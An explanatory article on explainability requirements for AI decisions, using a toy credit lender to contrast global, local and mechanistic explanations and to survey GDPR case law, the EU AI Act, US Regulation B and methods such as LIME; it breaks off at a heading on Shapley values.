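# Explainability requirements for AI decisions and what it means to assess the factors behind a model's output

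## Explaining how a system works and explaining one decision

Explainability in artificial intelligence is the ability to make an algorithm, or one of its results, understandable to people. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) trace research on the subject to the 1970s, when the hand-written rules of "expert systems" grew too complex for their users to follow. They date its revival to 2016 and attribute it partly to the spread of neural networks, which form their own internal rules from data, and to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which made explanation a matter of individual rights. Laws and ethical principles increasingly require that people affected by an AI decision be told which factors led to it.

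How much an explainability requirement demands depends on whether the explanation must cover the whole system or a single decision. A bank could publish a description of its credit model that doesn't help a rejected applicant understand her own case. It could also tell her exactly why it rejected her while revealing almost nothing about the model. The terms for these two kinds of explanation have never had settled meanings. Beaudouin and colleagues treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, but they note that some practitioners use "interpretability" for understanding a whole system and "explainability" for explaining a single decision.

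### A toy lender

A lender simple enough to work out by hand makes the terms concrete. Its *model* is a rule that turns facts about an applicant into a number. The *input* consists of two facts: whether the applicant has missed a payment, and whether the applicant has a low income. A missed payment adds 3 risk points and a low income adds 2. The total is the *score*. The lender compares the score with a *threshold* of 4, refuses anyone above it and approves everyone else, and that refusal or approval is the *decision*. With *m* and *l* standing for the two facts, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false:

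score = 3*m* + 2*l*, and the lender refuses if the score is greater than 4.

Only four kinds of applicant are possible.

| Missed payment | Low income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 2 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 3 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Refuse |

A *factor* is anything about a case that may influence the output, so this lender uses two. The score and the decision are both outputs, but every factor moves the score, while the decision changes only when the score crosses 4. For example, an applicant with a good income and a missed payment scores worse than one with the same income and a clean record, but both get the loan.

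### The system, its mechanism and the single decision

An explanation of the system, which researchers call a global explanation, describes how the model treats cases in general. For the toy lender, it might be that missed payments and low income both count against an applicant, that missed payments count for more, and that only people with both problems fail. An explanation of a decision, or local explanation, describes why one input led to one output. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives "The loan was rejected due to a low income" as an example of a local explanation and "every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan" as an example of a global one. Fresz and colleagues argue that the type of explanation the law needs depends on the interest at stake. A rejected applicant wants the reasons in her own case, whereas someone judging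 whether a product is safe has to know about the whole model.

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) draws the same distinction between "system functionality" and "specific decisions", and adds that what a lender can explain depends on timing. Before a credit decision, the lender can describe only the system: the types of data it considers, the purpose of the score and the likely consequences. Afterwards, it can also describe the individual case, including which data it considered and how it weighted them. The paper makes an exception for simple or linear models that the lender discloses in full, since people can then predict the reasons in advance. The toy lender uses a model of this kind, so applicants who have seen the points can work out the reasons for a refusal before they apply.

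For most real systems, a general account of how the system works does not explain a particular decision. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) imagines a credit model that gives income half of the overall weight, and an applicant who is refused because of her credit history. If the bank tells her that income counts for 50 percent, it describes the model accurately but misleads her about why she was refused.

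The *internal mechanism* is the computation inside a model that turns an input into an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of mechanistic interpretability, which is research that identifies the internal components and steps by which a neural network produces its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues contrast this research with behavioural study, which looks only at inputs and outputs, and point out that two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations. Suppose a second toy lender has no points, only a rule to refuse anyone who has both a missed payment and a low income. It makes the same decision as the first lender in all four rows of the table, so an outsider who could only submit applications and read the decisions could not tell the two apart. But the first lender gives a missed payment more weight than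 a low income, while the second treats them equally.

Some writers don't distinguish between explaining a system as a whole and explaining its internal mechanism. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that global explanations of language models are sometimes called "mechanistic explanations". This is unfortunate, because how general an explanation is and how much it describes the model's internals are separate matters. An auditor can describe a system's general behaviour without examining its internals, by submitting thousands of applications and tabulating the results. A mechanistic explanation can also be local, covering only a single output. Barez and colleagues observe that most current methods for finding "circuits", the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour, trace how the model generated one specific token, a word or piece of a word.

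These distinctions also apply to a lender that pastes each application into a language model and asks it to approve or refuse. The input is now a text instead of a list of two facts. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, studies three ways to explain the model's answer: highlighted words in the input, a written reason, and a chain of reasoning that the model produces before it answers. Highlights are the most similar to the toy lender's points, since they often give each word a number for its importance. They also share a limitation with those points, because scores for single words cannot capture a match between words. In one of Sun's fact-checking examples, the verdict is supported by a name in the claim matching the same name in the evidence.

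Karimi (2026), in *Position*, separates "how" questions about a model's workings from "why" and "why not" questions about a particular output. He puts "How can I change my loan rejection?" in the second group. "Why are most successful applicants male?" fits neither group in his scheme because it concerns the world that produced the data, not the model.

### Three questions about one refusal

What should an explanation of a single decision contain? An influential answer came from a working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, reviewed the occasions on which US law demands explanations from people, such as judges passing sentence and employers facing discrimination claims. They found little consistency in when the law asks, and a good deal in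 what it asks for: whether and how certain inputs affected the outcome. From this they drew a principle. An explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input was "determinative or influential on the output". They also put the principle as three questions, of which an explanation should be able to answer at least one:

1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
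3. Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or different-looking cases the same one?

A list of the main factors, ideally in order of significance, helps people check that a decision-maker considered what it should have, such as a child's interests in a custody case, and ignored what it should not have considered. Asking whether changing a factor would have changed the decision is useful when that factor can be used properly or improperly. The group's example is race in college admissions. Comparing similar cases helps people check whether decisions are consistent. The group writes that a bank may properly treat income as decisive but should not give it different weight for similar applicants.

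Now take the toy applicant with both problems, whose total is 5. The missed payment is the main factor because it contributed 3 points, while the low income contributed 2. But removing either factor would change the decision, since she would score 2 without the missed payment or 3 without the low income, and the lender would approve her in both cases. If we compare her with similar applicants, the explanation depends on which applicant we choose. One with a low income and no missed payment scores 2 and gets the loan, so the difference between them is the missed payment. Another with a missed payment and a good income scores 3 and also gets the loan, and in that comparison the difference is income.

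All of these answers are true, but they differ on which factor mattered. If the lender reports only that the main reason was a missed payment, the applicant may conclude that she can do nothing, since she cannot undo a missed payment, even though a better-paid job would get her the loan. Because the working group asks for an answer to "at least one" question, a lender could satisfy its principle with the ranking and never mention that a better-paid job would change the decision.

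The same gap appears with real data. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) examined LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods of *feature attribution*, which give each input a number for its contribution to an output. The study tested whether the factors these methods ranked highest were necessary, by changing each one alone and checking whether the output reversed. On a standard set of German credit records, no top factor had a necessity score above 50 percent, and many were below 30. When a top factor was held fixed and the others were free to vary, the output could almost always be reversed, so the top factor was hardly ever sufficient for the decision. Higher-ranked factors did tend to be more necessary, but a top ranking was a poor guide to whether changing that factor would have changed the result.

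*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of attribution methods, distinguishes between dividing a prediction into parts, one for each factor, and determining how the prediction would change if someone changed a factor. Attribution methods do the first. The second is a causal question, which most of them answer only under assumptions that their users rarely state. The survey describes confusion between the two as a major source of misinterpretation when the stakes are high.

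### Faithful, plausible and justified

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with the input. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give a version that an auditor can test. They treat the explanation as a rule that takes the same input as the model and makes its own prediction. The explanation is locally faithful if its predictions match the model's on the case in question and on slight variations of it. Suppose the toy lender writes to its refused applicant, "We refused you because of your missed payment; your income played no part." This explanation amounts to a rule that refuses everyone with a missed payment. The rule matches the lender's decision in her case, but if her income were higher, the rule would still refuse her while the lender would approve her, so the explanation is not locally faithful. The explanation "We refused you because you had both problems"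 matches the lender's decision on every variation.

This test compares only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish the two toy lenders, whose decisions never differ. Yet the sentence "your missed payment counted for more than your income" is accurate for the lender with points and false for the lender with a single instruction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that existing tests of faithfulness rely on assumptions like this, including the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The toy lenders are a counterexample to that assumption. People disagree about whether an applicant is owed accuracy about the computation or only about how the decision would respond to changes.

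*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful at all. A letter that gave the applicant's short time at her current address as the reason for denial would sound reasonable to anyone who knows lending, even though the toy lender doesn't use address information. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and mistakenly believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

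An explanation can also help its readers without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misreported what the model had used. Sun therefore treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from the other two. Human approval cannot establish faithfulness, and perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach because any explanation simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring faithfulness by degree, so that one could say an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose. How to measure it remains unsettled, and part of Sun's thesis is about whether the existing measures for written chains of reasoning are reliable.

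*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that an explanation addresses how the system arrived at a prediction, while a *justification* addresses why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification may show that a decision is good without describing how the decision-maker reached it. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, writes more broadly about reasons that make a decision acceptable, which can include the rule behind it and the authority of whoever applied it. The toy lender could justify its refusal by showing that applicants with both problems usually default and that the law permits it to consider both. If the missed payment was a clerical error, the explanation "you had a missed payment on record and a low income" would still be faithful, but the refusal would be unjustified.

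### Five views on meeting the requirement

The toy lender is easy to explain because its whole model fits on one line, but people disagree about what to do when a model is more complex. Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that it is enough to vary the inputs and observe the output, without looking inside the model. Others want decisions made by a model that people can read directly, a position for which Jacovi and Goldberg cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to trace the model's computation, which would reveal differences that do not show in its behaviour. Another proposal, for decisions made by a language model, is to have the model report its own reasons in words. Górski and other critics think that people chiefly need a decision that someone can justify, test and overturn on appeal, and that technical explanation alone will not give them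 one.

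## What laws and principles ask about the factors in a decision

The law that applies to a refusal determines what an applicant can learn about it. A US lender has to give its principal reasons for refusing her but doesn't have to say how much her finances would need to improve. A company under EU data protection law has to explain how it used her data, and may be able to do so by telling her what change in the data would have changed the result, without ranking any factors. Both duties concern a single decision, and neither gives her a general right to see the model.

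### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to process someone's personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

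The duty to explain comes mainly from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which lets a person ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about the decision's significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without being asked.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR's phrase "the logic involved" referred to the system or the individual decision. The regulation mentions an explanation "of the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself. Wachter and colleagues relied heavily on this to argue in 2017 that no right to explanation existed. The EU's highest court settled the question in 2025, in a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

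### The refused phone contract

In the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator in Austria had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score, and that the company had infringed Article 15.

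"Equal weighting" describes the general form of a calculation. CK can't tell from it which of her data lowered her score, because two people whose data carry the same weights can still have very different results. A more basic problem was that the information the company gave CK showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month.

Although the 2019 decision was final, CK got nothing from it. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough, even though it had provided no further information since the decision. CK challenged the city in Vienna's Administrative Court. That court now had to specify what the company must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who listed four things as the minimum:

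- the personal data that the company had processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same points

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the rest was true.

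If the toy lender disclosed everything on the list, the refused applicant would learn that it used her missed payment and low income, that the formula was 3*m* + 2*l*, that these factors gave her 3 and 2 points, and where "low income" begins. She could then recalculate her score of 5. But the list does not include the threshold, so she still would not know that a score of 4 would have got her the loan. In CK's case, one company produced the score and another acted on it.

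This division of labour also raises the question of which company has to explain, which the Court of Justice had answered in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender or phone operator could say it had no access to the calculation. The Court suspended CK's case until it had decided SCHUFA's.

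The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what makes information "meaningful", whether CK must be able to verify it, and what should happen when the information includes trade secrets or other people's data. It worried that if nobody could verify an explanation, any controller could give a false one.

### What the Court required

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how "the mechanism involved" functions and of the result of the decision (paragraph 57). The Court uses "mechanism" to mean the procedure that turned a person's data into a credit profile, and does not mention anything like the components of a neural network. The right requires the controller to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58).

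Under paragraph 59, a controller cannot meet this duty by merely sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. In paragraph 60 the Court adopts earlier guidelines from European data protection authorities, under which the controller should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria and need not disclose the full algorithm. Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision, and the complexity of a system does not relieve the controller of the duty to explain. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further than the judgment and includes how the controller used the data. A lender that lets a language model decide on applications could therefore not justify withholding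 an explanation on the ground that nobody fully understands such models.

Paragraph 62 has attracted attention because it describes an explanation that a company could put in a letter. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it answers the second of the three questions that Doshi-Velez and colleagues set for explanations. The toy lender could write, "We would have approved you if you had not missed the payment, or if your income had been higher."

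The Court of Justice is cautious in this paragraph. It leaves the finding to the national court, addresses only profiling like that in the case, and offers the counterfactual as one possibility among others. It doesn't say how many variations a controller must report. A letter from the toy lender that mentioned only the missed payment would be accurate but incomplete.

It is also unclear how much of the expert's list still applies. The Court did not adopt the list as a minimum, and a complex formula is not a sufficient answer by itself. But a short and simple formula might be intelligible, and the other three items on the list seem close to what paragraph 61 requires.

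The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful to the calculation, not just plausible. In paragraph 65, the Court of Justice requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the "actual" profiling differed from the good result it had reported to CK. But the Court gave CK no means of checking the explanation herself. When asked about verification, it restated the duty to explain and added that a person can check the accuracy of her own data under the general right of access. Someone who suspects that an explanation is false would have to take it to an authority or a court.

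The judgment also leaves open how much of a model's inner workings the "principles" include. The two toy lenders from the previous section would write identical letters under paragraph 62, although only the lender that uses points gives a missed payment more weight than a low income. If that difference is part of the principles "actually applied", the letters are incomplete. But the court assesses an explanation mainly by whether it lets the person express her view and contest the decision, and the letter might well be enough for that.

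### Trade secrets

Austrian law had as a rule excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. It accepted that the right of access is not absolute and that trade secrets deserve protection, but said these limits cannot justify withholding all information.

A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must now give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. A judge could read the whole scoring formula and release only part of it, or none. Companies can still argue for secrecy, but they may have less reason to, since a sentence about what would have changed one result reveals much less of a formula than the expert's list would.

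### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to explanation for "high-risk" systems. *Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, gives the current wording. The person affected can ask the "deployer" to explain, clearly and meaningfully, what part the system played in the decision and what "the main elements of the decision taken" were. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, so someone refused a loan would ask the bank, not the company that developed the model.

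The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include AI for assessing people's creditworthiness and systems used in employment and education. It applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes one Annex III category, which the law firm Steptoe describes as safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

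Article 86 requires an explanation of the process and the individual decision, but not of the model's internal mechanism. Suppose a loan officer sees a risk score, reads the file and refuses the loan. To explain the system's role, the bank would have to tell the applicant how the officer used the score. The "main elements of the decision" could include something the officer noticed in the file that the model never processed. The Act doesn't define the phrase, so it is unclear whether the bank must also list the factors behind the score.

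The officer's involvement matters because the GDPR right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, whereas Article 86 covers any decision taken "on the basis of" a system's output. But Article 86(3) limits the new right to cases where EU law does not already provide it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes this to mean that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR explanation does not. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that the new right may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the older one. The SCHUFA judgment limits Article 86 further, since it brings many decisions with a human signature under the GDPR.

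BEUC also wants courts and companies to read Article 86 in the light of CK's case. It thinks an explanation should let people recognise breaches of the AI Act itself, such as a lack of effective oversight, so that they can complain to a supervisory authority. It asks the EU for guidelines to that effect and wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request. The argument from purpose is reasonable, because a right to complain is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether anything went wrong. The wording of Article 86 supports this reading less, since it refers to the decision and the system's role in it, and information about oversight or training data would go beyond both.

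### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has no practical effect until December 2027 because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU published the regulation on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the AI Act was due to apply.

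The published text on EUR-Lex keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. It defers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the deferral does not cover it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not amend the article either, since its changes skip from Article 77 to Article 95.

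However, Article 86 concerns decisions based on a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, belongs to the deferred Section 1. In a December 2025 presentation to member states, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission stated that obligations such as Article 86 "may already apply" but "do not yet have practical effect", because no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies.

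The Commission was describing its own proposal, which had a more flexible timetable, but the final text defers the same sections, so the reasoning still applies. The Commission's interpretation does not bind the courts. A borrower who was refused a loan could object that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already includes credit scoring. This objection seems weak, because a system on that list becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which also exempts some of the listed systems.

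Some credit models may be exempt from the Act even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111 on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the starting date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. On this wording, a private bank still using an unchanged scoring system from 2026 would not have to explain its decisions under Article 86, although its duties under the GDPR would continue.

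### Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive

Consumers who apply for credit have a more specific right. Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on credit agreements for consumers* (2023) applies where the assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer can then request human intervention from the creditor. This includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment of creditworthiness", covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their point of view and ask the creditor to review the assessment and the decision.

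The word "involves" makes this right broader than the GDPR's. A bank whose loan officers make the final decision cannot avoid it by arguing that the process was not solely automated. The creditor bears the duty even if a credit agency calculated the score. The provision requires both kinds of explanation: the logic of the processing, which concerns the system, and its effect on the decision, which concerns the individual case.

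Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws and had to apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. Ireland had still not published its legislation in May 2026. Such delays matter because a directive binds governments, and a consumer generally cannot enforce it against a private bank until her country has turned it into national law. After that, Article 86 of the AI Act may add little for ordinary consumer loans, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent right. Article 86 could matter more for mortgages, which the directive does not cover.

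### Principal reasons in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice. The creditor can state its reasons in the notice or tell a consumer that she has 60 days to request them. The reasons must be specific and include the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. A creditor cannot merely cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

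The official commentary on the regulation says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor must disclose any factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help. It also accepts several methods for selecting the principal reasons, and these can produce different lists for the same applicant.

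Regulation B therefore requires a creditor to give the factors in a particular decision, but the commentary states that the creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, the creditor can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The toy lender could comply by listing "payment history" and "income". Its applicant would learn which facts mattered, but not that a change in either one would have got her the loan. The letter that might satisfy the Court of Justice would tell her what would have changed the result, but would not have to indicate which factor weighed most.

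The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that refuses credit based on a credit score to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, ranked by their effect. The lender must still give the reasons required by Regulation B, because the factors that lowered the score may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing credit.

Language models don't fit neatly into these rules. Regulation B distinguishes statistically validated credit scoring systems from "judgmental" systems, which include every other way of evaluating applicants. A general-purpose language model that reads an application and answers "refuse" would probably be judgmental under that definition. But for judgmental systems, the commentary says the reasons must relate to factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, and in this case no person reviewed the application. The duty to give accurate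 reasons still applies, but the text doesn't define what it means for such a model to have "considered" a factor.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on complex models. In 2022 it took the position that a creditor may not use an algorithm so complex that the creditor cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it warned creditors not to pick the closest reason from the regulation's sample list if it did not accurately reflect the actual reason. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

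The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This withdrew its interpretation of the notice requirement, but the requirement still applies because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The Bureau's April 2026 rule amending Regulation B also kept the requirement. Neither the regulation nor the commentary contains an exception for complex models, so a court could reach the same conclusion as the 2022 circular without relying on it.

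States have begun to extend similar duties beyond credit. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, covered companies that use high-risk AI in areas such as employment, housing and insurance. After an adverse decision, they were to tell the person the principal reasons, how and to what degree the AI system contributed, and what types of data it processed and from which sources. The legislature postponed the act before it took effect. A newer Colorado law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, is due to start in January 2027.

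### Principles, guidance and Quebec's privacy law

International principles and official guidance use much of the same vocabulary as these laws, but ignoring them has fewer consequences. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued guidance with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020 that divides explanations into six types. Quebec's privacy law for private businesses, by contrast, is binding, and its wording on factors is unusually direct.

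| Text | What it asks for | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Plain information on the "factors, processes and/or logic" behind an output, "where feasible and useful" | Organisations and individuals that develop or operate AI, to those affected |
| NIST principles | Evidence or reasons for outputs, processes or both | No named party, to whoever the explanation is intended for |
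| UK guidance | Six types of explanation, each covering the process and the outcome | The organisation using AI, to the individual |
| Quebec privacy law | The reasons and the "principal factors and parameters" behind a decision | The business, to the individual on request |

Because the OECD's wording uses "and/or", an organisation could describe the general logic of its system, leave out the factors in the individual case, and still claim to follow the principle. The 2019 version joined "the factors, and the logic" and linked them to a person's ability to challenge the outcome. The revised version keeps that ability but lists it separately.

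NIST's principles give the organisation a similar choice between explaining outputs and explaining processes, but they are stricter about accuracy. An explanation must be understandable to its audience, and a separate principle, "explanation accuracy", requires it to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. These two requirements match the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. The remaining principle, "knowledge limits", has no counterpart in the credit laws. Under it, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output. A lender following this principle would decline to score an applicant whose circumstances were absent from its model's training data, instead of refusing her credit and explaining why.

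Only two of the six explanation types in the UK guidance deal directly with factors. A "rationale" explanation gives the reasons for a decision in plain language, and a "data" explanation covers what data the organisation used and how. The other types are responsibility, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. They cover matters such as whom to ask for a human review and what the organisation did to prevent bias. Some of this information resembles justification more than explanation, and a refused applicant may find it more useful than a list of factors if she thinks the system should not have judged her at all.

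Quebec's law applies to decisions based exclusively on automated processing. The business must tell the person about the automation by the time it informs her of the decision. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used, the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision, and that she has a right to have the information corrected. It must also let her present her observations to an employee who can review the decision. For the toy lender, "parameters" could mean the 3 points, the 2 points and the threshold of 4, and disclosing them would explain almost everything about the decision. In machine learning, parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model can have billions of them, and listing them would not explain the decision to the person who asked.

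## The view that varying the inputs is enough

A lender can find out why its model refused an applicant by resubmitting her application with one fact changed and seeing whether the answer changes. Some lawyers and computer scientists think this should be enough to meet an explainability requirement. The lender would have to explain how the facts in the applicant's file affected the decision, and it could work that out by running the model many times, without understanding how the model works internally.

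Doshi-Velez and colleagues base their argument on what the law already requires of people. A judge who explains a sentence has to give her reasons, but she doesn't have to describe the state of her neurons, which would be useless to the defendant. The group sees no more use in a record of the "flow of bits" through an AI system. A model is easier to examine than a judge in one respect, because an operator can run it again on the same input. People often give inaccurate accounts of their own reasons, and social pressure can affect what they say. To rerun a decision, though, the operator must have stored the input and a copy of the model. A doctor can usually explain a diagnosis months later without having planned to, but a lender that has deleted the file or replaced the model can no longer rerun the decision.

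Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that a person may want an explanation to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and that none of these aims requires knowledge of the model's internal logic. Their example is a letter telling an applicant that the lender refused her because she earned £30,000 and would have approved her at £45,000. She can tell that the lender's income figure is wrong if she actually earns £50,000, or judge whether to reapply if she expects a raise.

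Probing also protects trade secrets, because the investigator never sees the formula. To learn whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can submit the same application with only the race changed. If the decision changes, race affected it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think this is enough information for legal purposes, although the company may want to know whether its data or its algorithm was at fault.

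### Measuring whether an explanation holds up

If a lender tells an applicant that it rejected her because of her income, and her income then rises, she can reasonably expect approval. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call this counterfactual faithfulness and require it only for related cases. An explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient should still hold for a similar patient who is less frail, but need not hold for a young cancer patient.

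The test of local faithfulness, which treats an explanation as a rule and compares it with the model, can also produce a numerical score. In the toy lender example, the letter gives the missed payment as the only reason, and that rule matches the lender's decisions for three of the four possible applicants.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require explanations to be faithful some proportion of the time, or only in certain contexts. This would let the model use more complicated logic in the few cases that need it. But a proportion does not show which explanations are wrong. The toy lender's letter is right 75 percent of the time but wrong about the one change its reader could make, finding a better-paid job.

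### Fitting a simple model around one case

The three main methods of probing all run the model on altered inputs, but they summarise the results differently. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It replaces the complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly near the case in question:

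1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text, each either present or absent.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are most similar to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the recorded outputs. The weights are the explanation.

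In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the original model, π is the weight given to each copy according to its similarity, L measures how far *g* and *f* disagree on the weighted copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty is often a cap on the number of words.

For the toy lender's score, this method recovers the weights exactly, 3 for a missed payment and 2 for a low income, because the score is already a weighted sum. It can only approximate the lender's decision. If we write refusal as 1 and approval as 0 and count all four applicants equally, the best-fitting sum gives each factor a weight of ½ and adds a constant of −¼. For the applicant with both problems, it predicts ¾ instead of 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum when a model is strongly non-linear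 near the case, and they suggest telling the user how well the sum fits.

Even an approximate explanation can expose a bad model that scores well on accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on messages not used in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

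LIME is less dependable for explaining one decision to one person. *Why Should I Trust You?* calls the method fairly robust to noise from the random copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in the fitting process that users should not overlook. The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines to a wavy curve around the same point and found that the line could slope up or down depending on how much of the curve it covered. Two honest analysts could therefore give an applicant opposite answers about whether increasing an input would help her.

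### Sharing out the output with Shapley values

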